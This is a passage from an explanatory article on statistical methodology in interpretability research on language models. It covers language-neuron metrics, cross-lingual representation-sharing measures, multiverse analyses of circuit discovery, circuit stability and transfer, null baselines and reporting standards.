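Zhao and colleagues also split the variation in the top neurons' emotion responses into a part common to all languages and a part specific to each one. The common part ranged from 30 per cent of the variation in Qwen to 59 per cent in MiniCPM. They estimate that sampling error explains little of the rest. But because the study used only one collection of recordings per language, the language-specific part could reflect differences between the recordings as well as between the languages.

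### Neurons that prefer one language

Other studies look for neurons that respond mainly to one language. A common test is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Write r_k for the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, meaning that its activation is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates gives

p_k = r_k / Σ_j r_j

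If every language supplies the same number of tokens, p_k is the probability that a token comes from language k, given that the neuron is active on it. LAPE is the entropy of these probabilities:

LAPE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

It measures how uncertain we still are about the language once we know that the neuron is active. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and it reaches its maximum, ln L for L languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them. For three languages the maximum is 1.10 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Here are two neurons:

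| Neuron | Activation rates | p_k | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125 | 1.09 |

Neuron A looks highly specific to the first language, although it is inactive on 98 per cent of that language's tokens. Dividing by the sum removed the information about how active it is, so a neuron that is active on a single token in the whole dataset gets a perfect score of zero. In a sample of 1,000 tokens per language, neuron A's score would come from about 22 activations.

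LAPE therefore needs an activity filter, such as a rule that a neuron must be active on at least 5 per cent of tokens in some language. This would exclude A and keep B. The researcher also has to decide how low the entropy must be. A fixed threshold isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of languages, because the maximum entropy rises from 1.10 with three languages to 1.95 with seven. A percentile cut, such as the lowest 1 per cent of neurons, avoids this problem but always selects some neurons, even in a model where none is language-specific. Shuffling the language labels of the texts and repeating the analysis would show how low the entropy of the lowest 1 per cent gets by chance. The number of neurons selected also depends on whether the percentile is calculated before or after the activity filter. If 40,000 of 100,000 neurons pass the filter, 1 per cent is 400 neurons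 after filtering and 1,000 before.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that subtracts λ times a neuron's highest activation rate from its entropy, which gives active neurons lower scores. With λ = 1, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.49, so A still looks more specific. With λ = 2, A scores 0.33 and B scores −0.11, so B looks more specific even though it has almost no language preference.

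The choice of languages also affects the result. A neuron with activation rates of 0.3 in French and 0.01 in both Chinese and Japanese has an entropy of 0.28. Adding Spanish, if the neuron's rate there is also 0.3, raises its entropy to 0.84. The neuron may then drop off the list of French neurons even though its response to French has not changed.

### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE uses only the sign of an activation. Suppose a neuron's activations are always between 3 and 4 on English and between 1 and 2 on French and Spanish. The activation rate is 1 in all three languages, so LAPE is at its maximum, even though a single activation is enough to identify English.

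The method that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes compares the full distributions of activations instead. If f_k(v) is the density of a neuron's activations v in language k, the overlap of two languages is

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(f_k(v), f_m(v)) dv

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between the groups is as low as possible. If English overlaps with French by 0.1 and with Spanish by 0.2, while French and Spanish overlap by 0.8, separating English leaves a highest overlap of 0.2. Any other division leaves 0.8. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set, provided that the highest overlap is below a cut-off. This cut-off is again a percentile, so the method shares that weakness with LAPE.

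The paper compared the two methods on the same text in seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method 2,972 for single languages. Only 989 were on both lists, a Jaccard index of 0.15, so changing the definition of a language neuron changed most of the list even with the same model and data.

To test the neurons, the team replaced their activations with the average from the other languages and measured the loss in the model's ability to predict text:

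| Neurons selected by | Number | Loss in the neuron's own language | Loss in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Only the new method | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| Only LAPE | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

The paper summarises these results as ratios, including one of 203 for the neurons on both lists. That ratio has a denominator of about 0.001, so the losses themselves are more informative. They suggest that the new method finds influential neurons that LAPE misses. The new method selects neurons with large differences between languages, so the replacement may move them further. That distance alone doesn't explain the effect, because moving random neurons by a matching distance caused only about 1 per cent of the damage.

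The effect of the definition is clearest in English and Chinese. Replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable loss in English, while replacing those of the new method's English neurons caused a loss of 1.47. Between 63 and 72 per cent of these neurons have a negative average activation on English text. Of the neurons the new method associated with Chinese, 93 per cent were shared with other languages, most often in the set containing Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of that pair's neurons caused a loss of 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, whereas replacing those of the Chinese-only neurons caused a loss of only 0.01 in Chinese. A study without Japanese might have reported many of the pair's neurons as Chinese neurons.

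### When vectors crowd into a narrow cone

Some researchers measure how similar a model's representations of different languages are, rather than studying individual neurons. Their results can depend on anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activation vectors to lie within a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The original similarity was high because of the large component they share. A few directions also often account for nearly all of the variance, so a measure that keeps only those directions can miss what the others contain.

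Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of sharing on 21 models, using 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages:

- Linear CKA compares the similarities between sentences in one language with those between their translations.
- Average neuron correlation (ANC) correlates each neuron's activations on sentences and their translations, takes the absolute value and averages over neurons.
- Dominance keeps the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variance, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's tokens, and reports the share of tokens that fit another language better than their own.
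- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours and combines two shares: tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours, and other languages that appear as a neighbour at least once.

They also trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in the other languages. The average result is the transfer score in this table, which shows four of the models:

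| Model | Directions kept | Dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The dominance measure shows no more sharing in XGLM, which was trained on 30 languages, than in OPT, which was trained mostly on English. XGLM ranks ahead of OPT on the other three measures and on the transfer score.

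The high values for BLOOM and Qwen3 are misleading too. The first step leaves only two of their 4,096 directions. A classifier trained to recognise the language from these two directions did no better than chance, but one trained on the discarded directions was 96 to 99 per cent accurate. If the two directions contain no information about language, a token will fit its own language best about one time in ten, which gives a dominance of about 0.9, almost exactly the value for Qwen3. High dominance therefore shows that the two remaining directions lack language information, which the model still keeps in the others.

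CKA differs little between models, which Holmström and colleagues attribute to the direction that all vectors share. But their formula first subtracts each neuron's mean, which removes a constant shift. A few directions with very high variance could still dominate the result. The small-sample bias that Murphy and colleagues described may also contribute, since Holmström's team used the uncorrected formula with 1,012 sentences and up to 5,120 neurons.

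Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for dominance and 0.14 for CKA. The models come from only five families, which differ in many ways, so the team also shuffled the transfer scores within each family. Only ILO's correlation remained significant (p = 0.014). The team therefore recommends ILO, but not as a validated measure of sharing.

Even ILO doesn't correlate with transfer in every model family. The largest XGLM model has the best transfer score of its family, about 0.60, and the lowest ILO, 0.24. Across the five XGLM models, the rank correlation between ILO and transfer score is about −0.1. ILO also doesn't measure whether neighbouring tokens mean the same thing, so names, numbers and punctuation shared by many languages could raise it. All four measures correlate somewhat with the overlap between languages' vocabularies.

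Averaging tokens into sentences can change these results as much as changing the model does. BLOOM-7.1B has a dominance of 0.79 with tokens and 0 with sentence averages. ILO predicts transfer about equally well either way, but subtracting the mean vector changes it by at most 0.01 with tokens and by up to 0.13 with sentence averages.

The team recommends reporting any measure of sharing together with the average cosine similarity between random vectors and the number of directions needed for 98 per cent of the variance. The cosine similarity would not have revealed the problem with dominance, because it is 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but the number of directions would have, because it was exactly two for every model with high dominance.

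## Checking the result against other reasonable analyses

Every step so far has several reasonable options, and changing one choice sometimes changed the finding. A researcher who has tried only one option at each step doesn't know whether a colleague who made other, equally reasonable choices would have reached the same conclusion. The direct way to find out is to run the other analyses too.

### Running every combination

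A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable combinations of choices on the same material and reports how the conclusion varies. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, traces the method to psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as significant. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed reporting the results of all defensible ways to process the data. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson later introduced the specification curve, which plots the results in order and shows the choices that produced each one below it.

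For an interpretability study, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the choices and, for each one, the options that a competent researcher could defend, with a published source for every option.
2. Before seeing any results, fix the rule that turns a result into a claim.
3. Run every combination and record the ones that fail.
4. Run the same analyses on a null baseline, such as random units.
5. Report the share of analyses behind each claim and how often two analyses disagree.

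The three attention heads from the section on combining scores make a small example. On five prompts, A scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, B scored 1 every time, and C scored 4, −4, 4, −4 and 0. The claim is which head comes first, and the choices are how to normalise the scores on each prompt and how to aggregate them:

| Normalisation | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
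| L1 | A | B | C |
| L2 | B | B | C |

B has the largest share, with four of the nine analyses. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different claims. If n_c of N analyses lead to claim c,

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With counts of 2, 4 and 3, this gives 1 − 20/72, or 0.72.

We can find which choice causes the disagreement by comparing only analyses that share an option. The flip rate falls to 0.22 among pairs with the same aggregation rule but rises to 0.89 among pairs with the same normalisation. Agreeing on an aggregation rule would therefore remove most of the disagreement, while agreeing on a normalisation would remove none.

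### The options for testing a circuit

Circuit research has an unusually long list of options. Miller and colleagues set out six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation, which means overwriting activations to remove their contribution:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | heads and feed-forward blocks; the separate inputs of each head; single neurons; sparse features |
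| What to overwrite | components; connections; whole paths from input to output |
| What to put in its place | activations from another prompt; zeros; an average; noise |
| Which tokens | all; specific positions |
| Direction | remove the signal from a normal run; restore it to a corrupted one |
| Which set | the circuit; everything outside it |

These options allow 384 combinations, although some would make little sense. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same combination.

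The options don't all test the same thing. Suppose the task is to complete a sentence with the right name. If a researcher replaces each activation outside the circuit with its average over such sentences, the averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right one. If she replaces those activations with zeros, the circuit also has to supply the information that the next word is a name. A circuit can therefore pass the first test and fail the second without contradiction. A multiverse analysis that includes both will count some differences in what was tested as conflicting results.

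### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale's study, a single-author preprint from August 2026, applies the procedure to GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. The grid combines seven ways of scoring connections, seven kinds of ablation, up to four ways of corrupting the prompts, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Of the 18,480 planned analyses, 2,640 used a scoring method that crashed every time. The other 15,840 were completed, but in 8,279 of them no circuit passed the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim.

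A fixed program turns each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The main version of the statement gives the part of the network where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements.

The claims differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The highest possible flip rate with nine claims is about 89 per cent. The commonest claim, "early layers, distributed", had 41.1 per cent of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5 per cent. Fixing one choice at a time didn't help much:

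| Choice fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 |
| Kind of ablation | 0.701 |
| Scoring method | 0.702 |
| Threshold | 0.707 |
| Corruption | 0.709 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 |
| Seed | 0.731 |

The discarded analyses make these figures harder to interpret, because some metrics lost far more analyses than others. Only 0.3 per cent of analyses failed to produce a claim when the metric was comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance suffers without the circuit. The failure rate was 78 per cent for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness was meant to supply a quarter of the claims but supplied 52 per cent. It also accounts for 77 per cent of the pairs that share a metric, so the 0.594 in the table mostly reflects comprehensiveness.

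Nobody knows which claims the discarded analyses would have supported. If all of them had supported the most common claim, its share would be 72 per cent, which still leaves more than a quarter of analyses not supporting it. If none of them had, its share would be 20 per cent.

The table also shows the effect of fixing only one choice at a time, so it can miss choices whose effects depend on each other. Mahale found that the combination of ablation and corruption accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). Fixing both might therefore lower the flip rate much more than fixing either one alone.

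### How much of the disagreement is about size

The threshold rule selects circuit size from ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges, and size isn't one of the choices in the grid. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27, a much larger drop than from fixing any of the seven choices.

The apparent contradiction between the two most common claims, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", is largely a contrast between very large circuits and small ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges have the same claim. It must be "early layers, distributed", because no other class of distributed circuits has that many members. These circuits make up 87 per cent of the class.

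Size also affects the overlap between circuits. The median pair has a Jaccard index of 0.04, which Mahale describes as nearly disjoint. But in 18 per cent of all pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000, so their index cannot exceed 0.001.

Still, size doesn't explain everything. The 0.27 includes the two largest sizes, where the claim never varies. Without them, the flip rate between circuits of the same size is 0.45. As a null baseline, Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes:

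| Edges in the circuit | Circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Small discovered circuits produce more consistent claims than random ones, so the discovery methods detect something about the model. At 500 edges or more, random circuits produce the more consistent claims because they become uninformative. A random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, so every such set leads to the same claim.

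This also explains a confusing result in the paper. Over all pairs, discovered circuits disagree more than random ones, but over pairs of the same size they disagree less. The missing figures, for pairs of different sizes, follow from Mahale's counts:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Discovered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Different sizes | 79% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All | 100% | 0.73 | 0.68 |

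Most pairs contain circuits of different sizes, so these pairs determine the overall result. Random circuits disagree less often in them because the large random circuits all lead to the same claim. The figures for same-size pairs, 0.27 and 0.42, are the fairer comparison, though more than half of those pairs come from circuits with just ten edges.

### Why new prompts seem not to matter

Each seed in the grid selects a different sample of prompts, and fixing the seed lowers the flip rate by only 0.001. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found that resampling the prompts could change a large part of a circuit.

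The nine small analyses of heads A, B and C help to reconcile these results. Fixing the normalisation didn't reduce disagreement there, yet analyses that differed only in normalisation disagreed 22 per cent of the time. Similarly, Mahale's figure shows that two analyses with the same prompts agree hardly more often than two with different prompts, but it doesn't show how often new prompts alone change the claim. Comparing the five seeds within each combination of the other options would show that.

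Another difference is that Méloux and colleagues compared individual edges, whereas Mahale compared layers and size classes. Two circuits of ten edges can have no edges in common and still both count as "late layers, sparse". The grid also has only two prompt variants, so it provides little evidence about the differences between templates that Wu and colleagues found.

### Networks with nothing to find

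Random edges from a trained network can show whether a method selects better edges than chance, but not whether it would also produce a convincing result in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test for that. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

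The test repeats the whole analysis on B randomised versions of the network. If m of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a useful test doesn't need many.

The paper applied this check to probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on some information about which words are in the text, and that can be enough for a probe. In a test of parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

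What to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In one study of whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, which supports the claim that the layers add something. If the researchers had used random guessing as the baseline, they would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings.

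These experiments don't include circuits. A fully random network can't do the task, so a circuit's faithfulness ratio would again have a denominator close to zero. An absolute error would be a safer score for this test.

### Different circuits that do the same job

The disagreement between Mahale's circuits would be less troubling if they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues reported evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation.

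They kept the task and the method fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The model had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the right answer is D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens, or from a control set with a natural mixture. Using five Pythia models and three fresh sets of prompts per condition, they found 75 circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

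| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands have a Jaccard index of only 0.37, but two from the same band have an index of only 0.39, so most of the difference comes from which prompts were sampled. These circuits also work nearly as well on other bands as on their own. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the accuracy.

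Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured transfer by starting from the connections common to all five conditions and adding those specific to one band. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band itself. In each model, though, the gain equals the gap between the common core and the full circuit, so the team seems to have added everything outside the core, including connections shared by several bands. If so, the figures describe how whole circuits transfer and can't isolate the effect of connections unique to one band.

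To check that their test doesn't always find transfer, the team trained small networks in which one token at the start of the prompt determines whether the network copies an answer from the prompt or recalls it from a memorised table. The team confirmed that six networks used separate components for the two rules by disabling attention heads or feed-forward blocks. Circuits for one rule transferred almost perfectly to new prompts that used the same rule. The parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer score of −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

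Averaging over bands hides one exception to the general pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rare-word bands were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits from the two common-word bands were only 72 per cent accurate on rare words. The team attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That may be right, but a gap of 20 percentage points means the circuits aren't interchangeable in practice. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, with scores of 0.94 to 0.99, but the difference between rare and common words was reversed in four of the five models.

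The type of ablation also matters. When activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, the extra gain on a circuit's own band was small but statistically significant in every model. It disappeared when they were replaced with zeros, which the team takes as evidence that it was an artefact. However, zeros reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, so there was little left to compare. With average activations, the extra gain in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, at least twice as large as with corrupted prompts, but not statistically significant. A little specialisation therefore remains possible.

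The choice of what counts as part of a circuit had an even larger effect. In Pythia-1.4B, using only the connections common to all five conditions gave 12 per cent accuracy. When the team kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. Many studies evaluate circuits this more generous way, which would make almost any two circuits for a task look equally good.

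The team compared each circuit with a null baseline of 100 random edge sets of the same size. All 75 circuits beat all of their random sets, so each has a p-value of 0.01 by the formula above. This test is easy to pass because a random set may not contain a connected path from the input to the output.

### Whether two circuits share a mechanism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of why equal performance can't show which circuit is right. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B always gives the right output. These two circuits share no components, and both are as small as possible.

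A researcher has to intervene on the components to distinguish the A-only and B-only circuits from the full network. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the B-only circuit still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 distinguishes the A-only circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every case. If one analyst had reported A and another had reported B, each would have found a working circuit but missed half of the mechanism.

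The transfer results are compatible with this situation. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence whether the model contains several independent pathways or the algorithm just picks different connections from one redundant mechanism. They also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped activations at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models. These swaps worked best in late layers, and in two of the models they worked best in the last layer. By that point the activations may already contain the answer, so the swaps provide limited evidence about how the model produced it.

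Mahale rejects the idea that the circuits in the multiverse are versions of one mechanism, because they don't succeed and fail on the same prompts. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two circuits are both right or both wrong on a share p_o of prompts, and would be on a share p_e by chance,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the chance rate, which gives a kappa of 0.015.

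This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about 51 per cent of the time. If the test is a choice between the two names in the sentence, as is usual for this task, that is close to chance, and there is no reason to expect two circuits that perform near chance to agree.

Kappa is also a poor guide to whether two accurate circuits share a mechanism. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts and make their five mistakes on different ones. They agree on 90 prompts, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is −0.05. Yet they could share a mechanism and differ only in which difficult prompts they get wrong.

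In the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and only 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. By Mahale's argument, even circuits from the same band would have different mechanisms, although they performed equally well on each other's prompts. A kappa near zero shows that two circuits' mistakes don't coincide, but the circuits could still compute the answer in the same way.

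Mahale varied the analysis and tested whether the resulting descriptions agree, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and tested whether each circuit still works. Both results can hold, because two circuits may do the same job even when one analyst reports early layers and the other reports late ones. Good transfer supports a claim about what a circuit does, but the descriptions must also agree to support a claim about where the mechanism is.

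A more direct comparison would take only the circuits in Mahale's grid that perform the task well, group them by size, and test them with interventions on individual components. If the circuits predict the full model's response equally well, the differences between them probably reflect redundancy. If they don't, the interventions will show which circuits are incomplete.

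## Reporting the choices and the uncertainty

Two published circuits for the same task may differ because the models work differently, or because one researcher averaged the scores and the other took medians. Readers can tell which explanation is right only if both researchers report how they aggregated the scores.

Publishing the code helps, but a script that loads 1,000 prompts doesn't show whether the finding is meant to cover only those prompts, their template or English in general. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025), a framework for assessing repeated experiments in language processing, borrows from metrology, the science of measurement. In metrology, reproducibility means the precision of a set of results under specified conditions, so researchers have to state which conditions they kept the same and which they changed.

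### What to report

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Target population | An average can be accurate for one template and wrong for ordinary English. |
| Sampling and filters | Keeping only correct answers, for example, limits the finding to cases where the model succeeds. |
| Every reduction and normalisation, as formulas in order | Removing negative scores before or after adding them up can change which unit ranks first. |
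| Aggregation rule | The mean, the median and the selection frequency answer different questions. |
| Selection rule | A slightly different threshold can replace the whole list. |
| Separate numbers of examples, runs, models and languages | A thousand prompts on one network provide no evidence about other networks. |
| Source of the error bars | Resampling the prompts leaves out the variation between training runs. |
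| Null baseline | Random units or an untrained network may produce much of the same result. |
| Discarded cases | If half the analyses failed to produce a circuit, the other half may not be typical. |
| Results for each group beside the pooled result | A positive average can hide a group with no effect or a negative one. |
| Choices made after seeing results | A threshold that someone picked to suit the data makes the pattern look firmer than it is. |

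Here is a completed report for an invented study of whether negation words such as "not" and "never" make a classifier more likely to label a customer's email as a complaint.

| Item | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Target population | Complaints emailed to one retailer in 2025, in English, German and Turkish |
| Sampling and filters | 300 random complaints per language, from those that contain a word on the study's list of negations and that all five classifiers label correctly |
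| Reductions and normalisation | Integrated gradients of the complaint logit, from a baseline of zero embeddings; sum over embedding dimensions; sum over each word's tokens; division by the email's mean absolute word score |
| Aggregation rule | Mean score of an email's negations minus the mean score of its other words; mean over emails and runs in each language; equal weight for each language |
| Selection rule | The pattern holds in a language if its 95 per cent interval lies above zero |
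| Numbers | 900 emails, five training runs, one pre-trained model (XLM-R), three languages |
| Source of the error bars | 2,000 bootstrap draws of both training runs and emails |
| Null baseline | The same analysis with 200 random lists of equally common words; 95 per cent of the lists score between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Discarded cases | 22 per cent of English complaints, 25 per cent of German and 41 per cent of Turkish, all because of the filters |
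| Choices made after seeing results | Two extra German words on the list of negations |

The results and the conclusion might come out in either of these two ways, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| | Pattern holds everywhere | Pattern fails in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| German | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |
| Turkish | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) |
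| Mean of the three languages | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) |
| Runs with a positive mean | 5 of 5 in every language | 5 of 5 in English and German, 3 of 5 in Turkish |
| Conclusion | "In all three languages, the listed negations push classifiers fine-tuned from this model towards the complaint label." | "In English and German, the listed negations push classifiers fine-tuned from this model towards the complaint label. In Turkish there is no clear effect." |

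In the second case the mean over languages is still far above zero, so an abstract that gave only the 0.9 would mislead anyone who works with Turkish. Agreement between seeds in English and German doesn't help either, since it concerns variation between seeds rather than between languages.

The second conclusion also doesn't claim that the classifiers ignore negation in Turkish. Turkish usually marks negation with a suffix inside the verb, so "geldi" means "it arrived" and "gelmedi" means "it didn't arrive". A list of separate words misses most of these cases, so the list may be at fault. An interval that reaches 0.5 also doesn't rule out a modest effect.

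### A pass mark for stability

Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable. The researcher finds a circuit on each of at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits should exceed 0.8. They call the 0.8 threshold tentative, and ask researchers whose circuits fall short of it to add a caveat about the structure. Their own circuits had an average index of 0.561 under the bootstrap, so many published circuits would probably need the caveat.

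A fixed bar has different consequences for circuits of different sizes. If two circuits have k edges each and differ in one of them, their index is (k − 1)/(k + 1):

| Edges in each circuit | Jaccard index if one edge differs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.99 |

Two three-edge circuits therefore pass only if they are identical, while a 300-edge circuit can have 33 edges replaced and still pass. This matters in practice because the circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared across settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 33 edges. A one-edge circuit, like the one for agreement in GPT-2 small, can only score 0 or 1 against another one-edge circuit.

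At the other extreme, long lists overlap by chance. Two random picks of 128 of a model's 144 heads have an expected index of 0.80, so a study that leaves out only 16 heads could reach the threshold by choosing at random. The formula (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀) corrects for this, where J is the measured index and J₀ is the index expected by chance. It reduces an index of 0.8 to 0.79 for lists of ten heads, 0.70 for lists of 72 and 0 for lists of 128.

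The mean can also hide a second circuit. Suppose 90 of the 100 bootstrap datasets lead to one circuit and the other ten lead to another that shares no edges with it. The mean index is still 0.82, which passes. Listing how often each edge was selected would reveal the second circuit without further computation.

Even a perfect index wouldn't show that a circuit is correct. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, aggregating by sum and by median produced circuits with an index of 0.84, yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 75 per cent of prompts. That comparison varied the analysis, not the prompts, but bootstrap results can also be consistent and wrong, because resampling measures how much a result varies around its own average, and that variation can be small even when the method is biased.

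### A pass mark for the whole analysis

Mahale proposes a rule for multiverse analyses. It is meant for companies that would file a claim about their system with a regulator. If π* is the share of analyses that lead to the commonest claim, and α is the tolerated share of other claims, the evidence is good enough to file when

π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale chose tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent in advance, which require shares of 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The most common claim about GPT-2 small reached 41 per cent. Vaguer claims came closer, but even a statement with two possible versions reached only 73 per cent.

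The loosest of these tolerances allows more disagreement than it may seem to. If 80 per cent of the analyses support the most common claim, two analysts who each pick an analysis at random will disagree 32 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining analyses are divided among other claims. If 95 per cent support it, they will disagree about 10 per cent of the time.

The share π* also depends on which analyses the researcher includes. In the nine small analyses of heads A, B and C, the most common claim was that B comes first, which held in four. Without the median, C would have come first in three of the remaining six and B in only one. So π* is not the probability that a claim is true. Similarly, Mahale computes no p-values across the analyses because they form a designed grid rather than a random sample.

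This rule needs a null baseline too. In Mahale's study, random circuits with at least 1,000 edges all led to the same claim, so they would pass at any tolerance. A very vague claim, such as that the circuit contains at least one attention head, would also pass.

That is another reason to specify the possible claims before running anything. Mahale did so, drafted an abstract for each outcome, and kept a dated log of every deviation from the plan, noting whether each decision came before or after the affected result. The study also reports that the flip rate stays between 0.70 and 0.77 when the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" circuits move, so the choice of boundaries doesn't explain the disagreement.

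### Comparing an original number with its repeat

If a second team repeats a study and gets a slightly different number, both teams will want to know how large the difference is. Belz uses a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For n results with mean m and standard deviation s (dividing by n − 1),

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / (c₄(n) × |m|)

c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

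where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average, and dividing by c₄ corrects this for normally distributed results. It is 0.80 for two results and 0.94 for five. The original study has no special status in the formula, which treats all n results alike.

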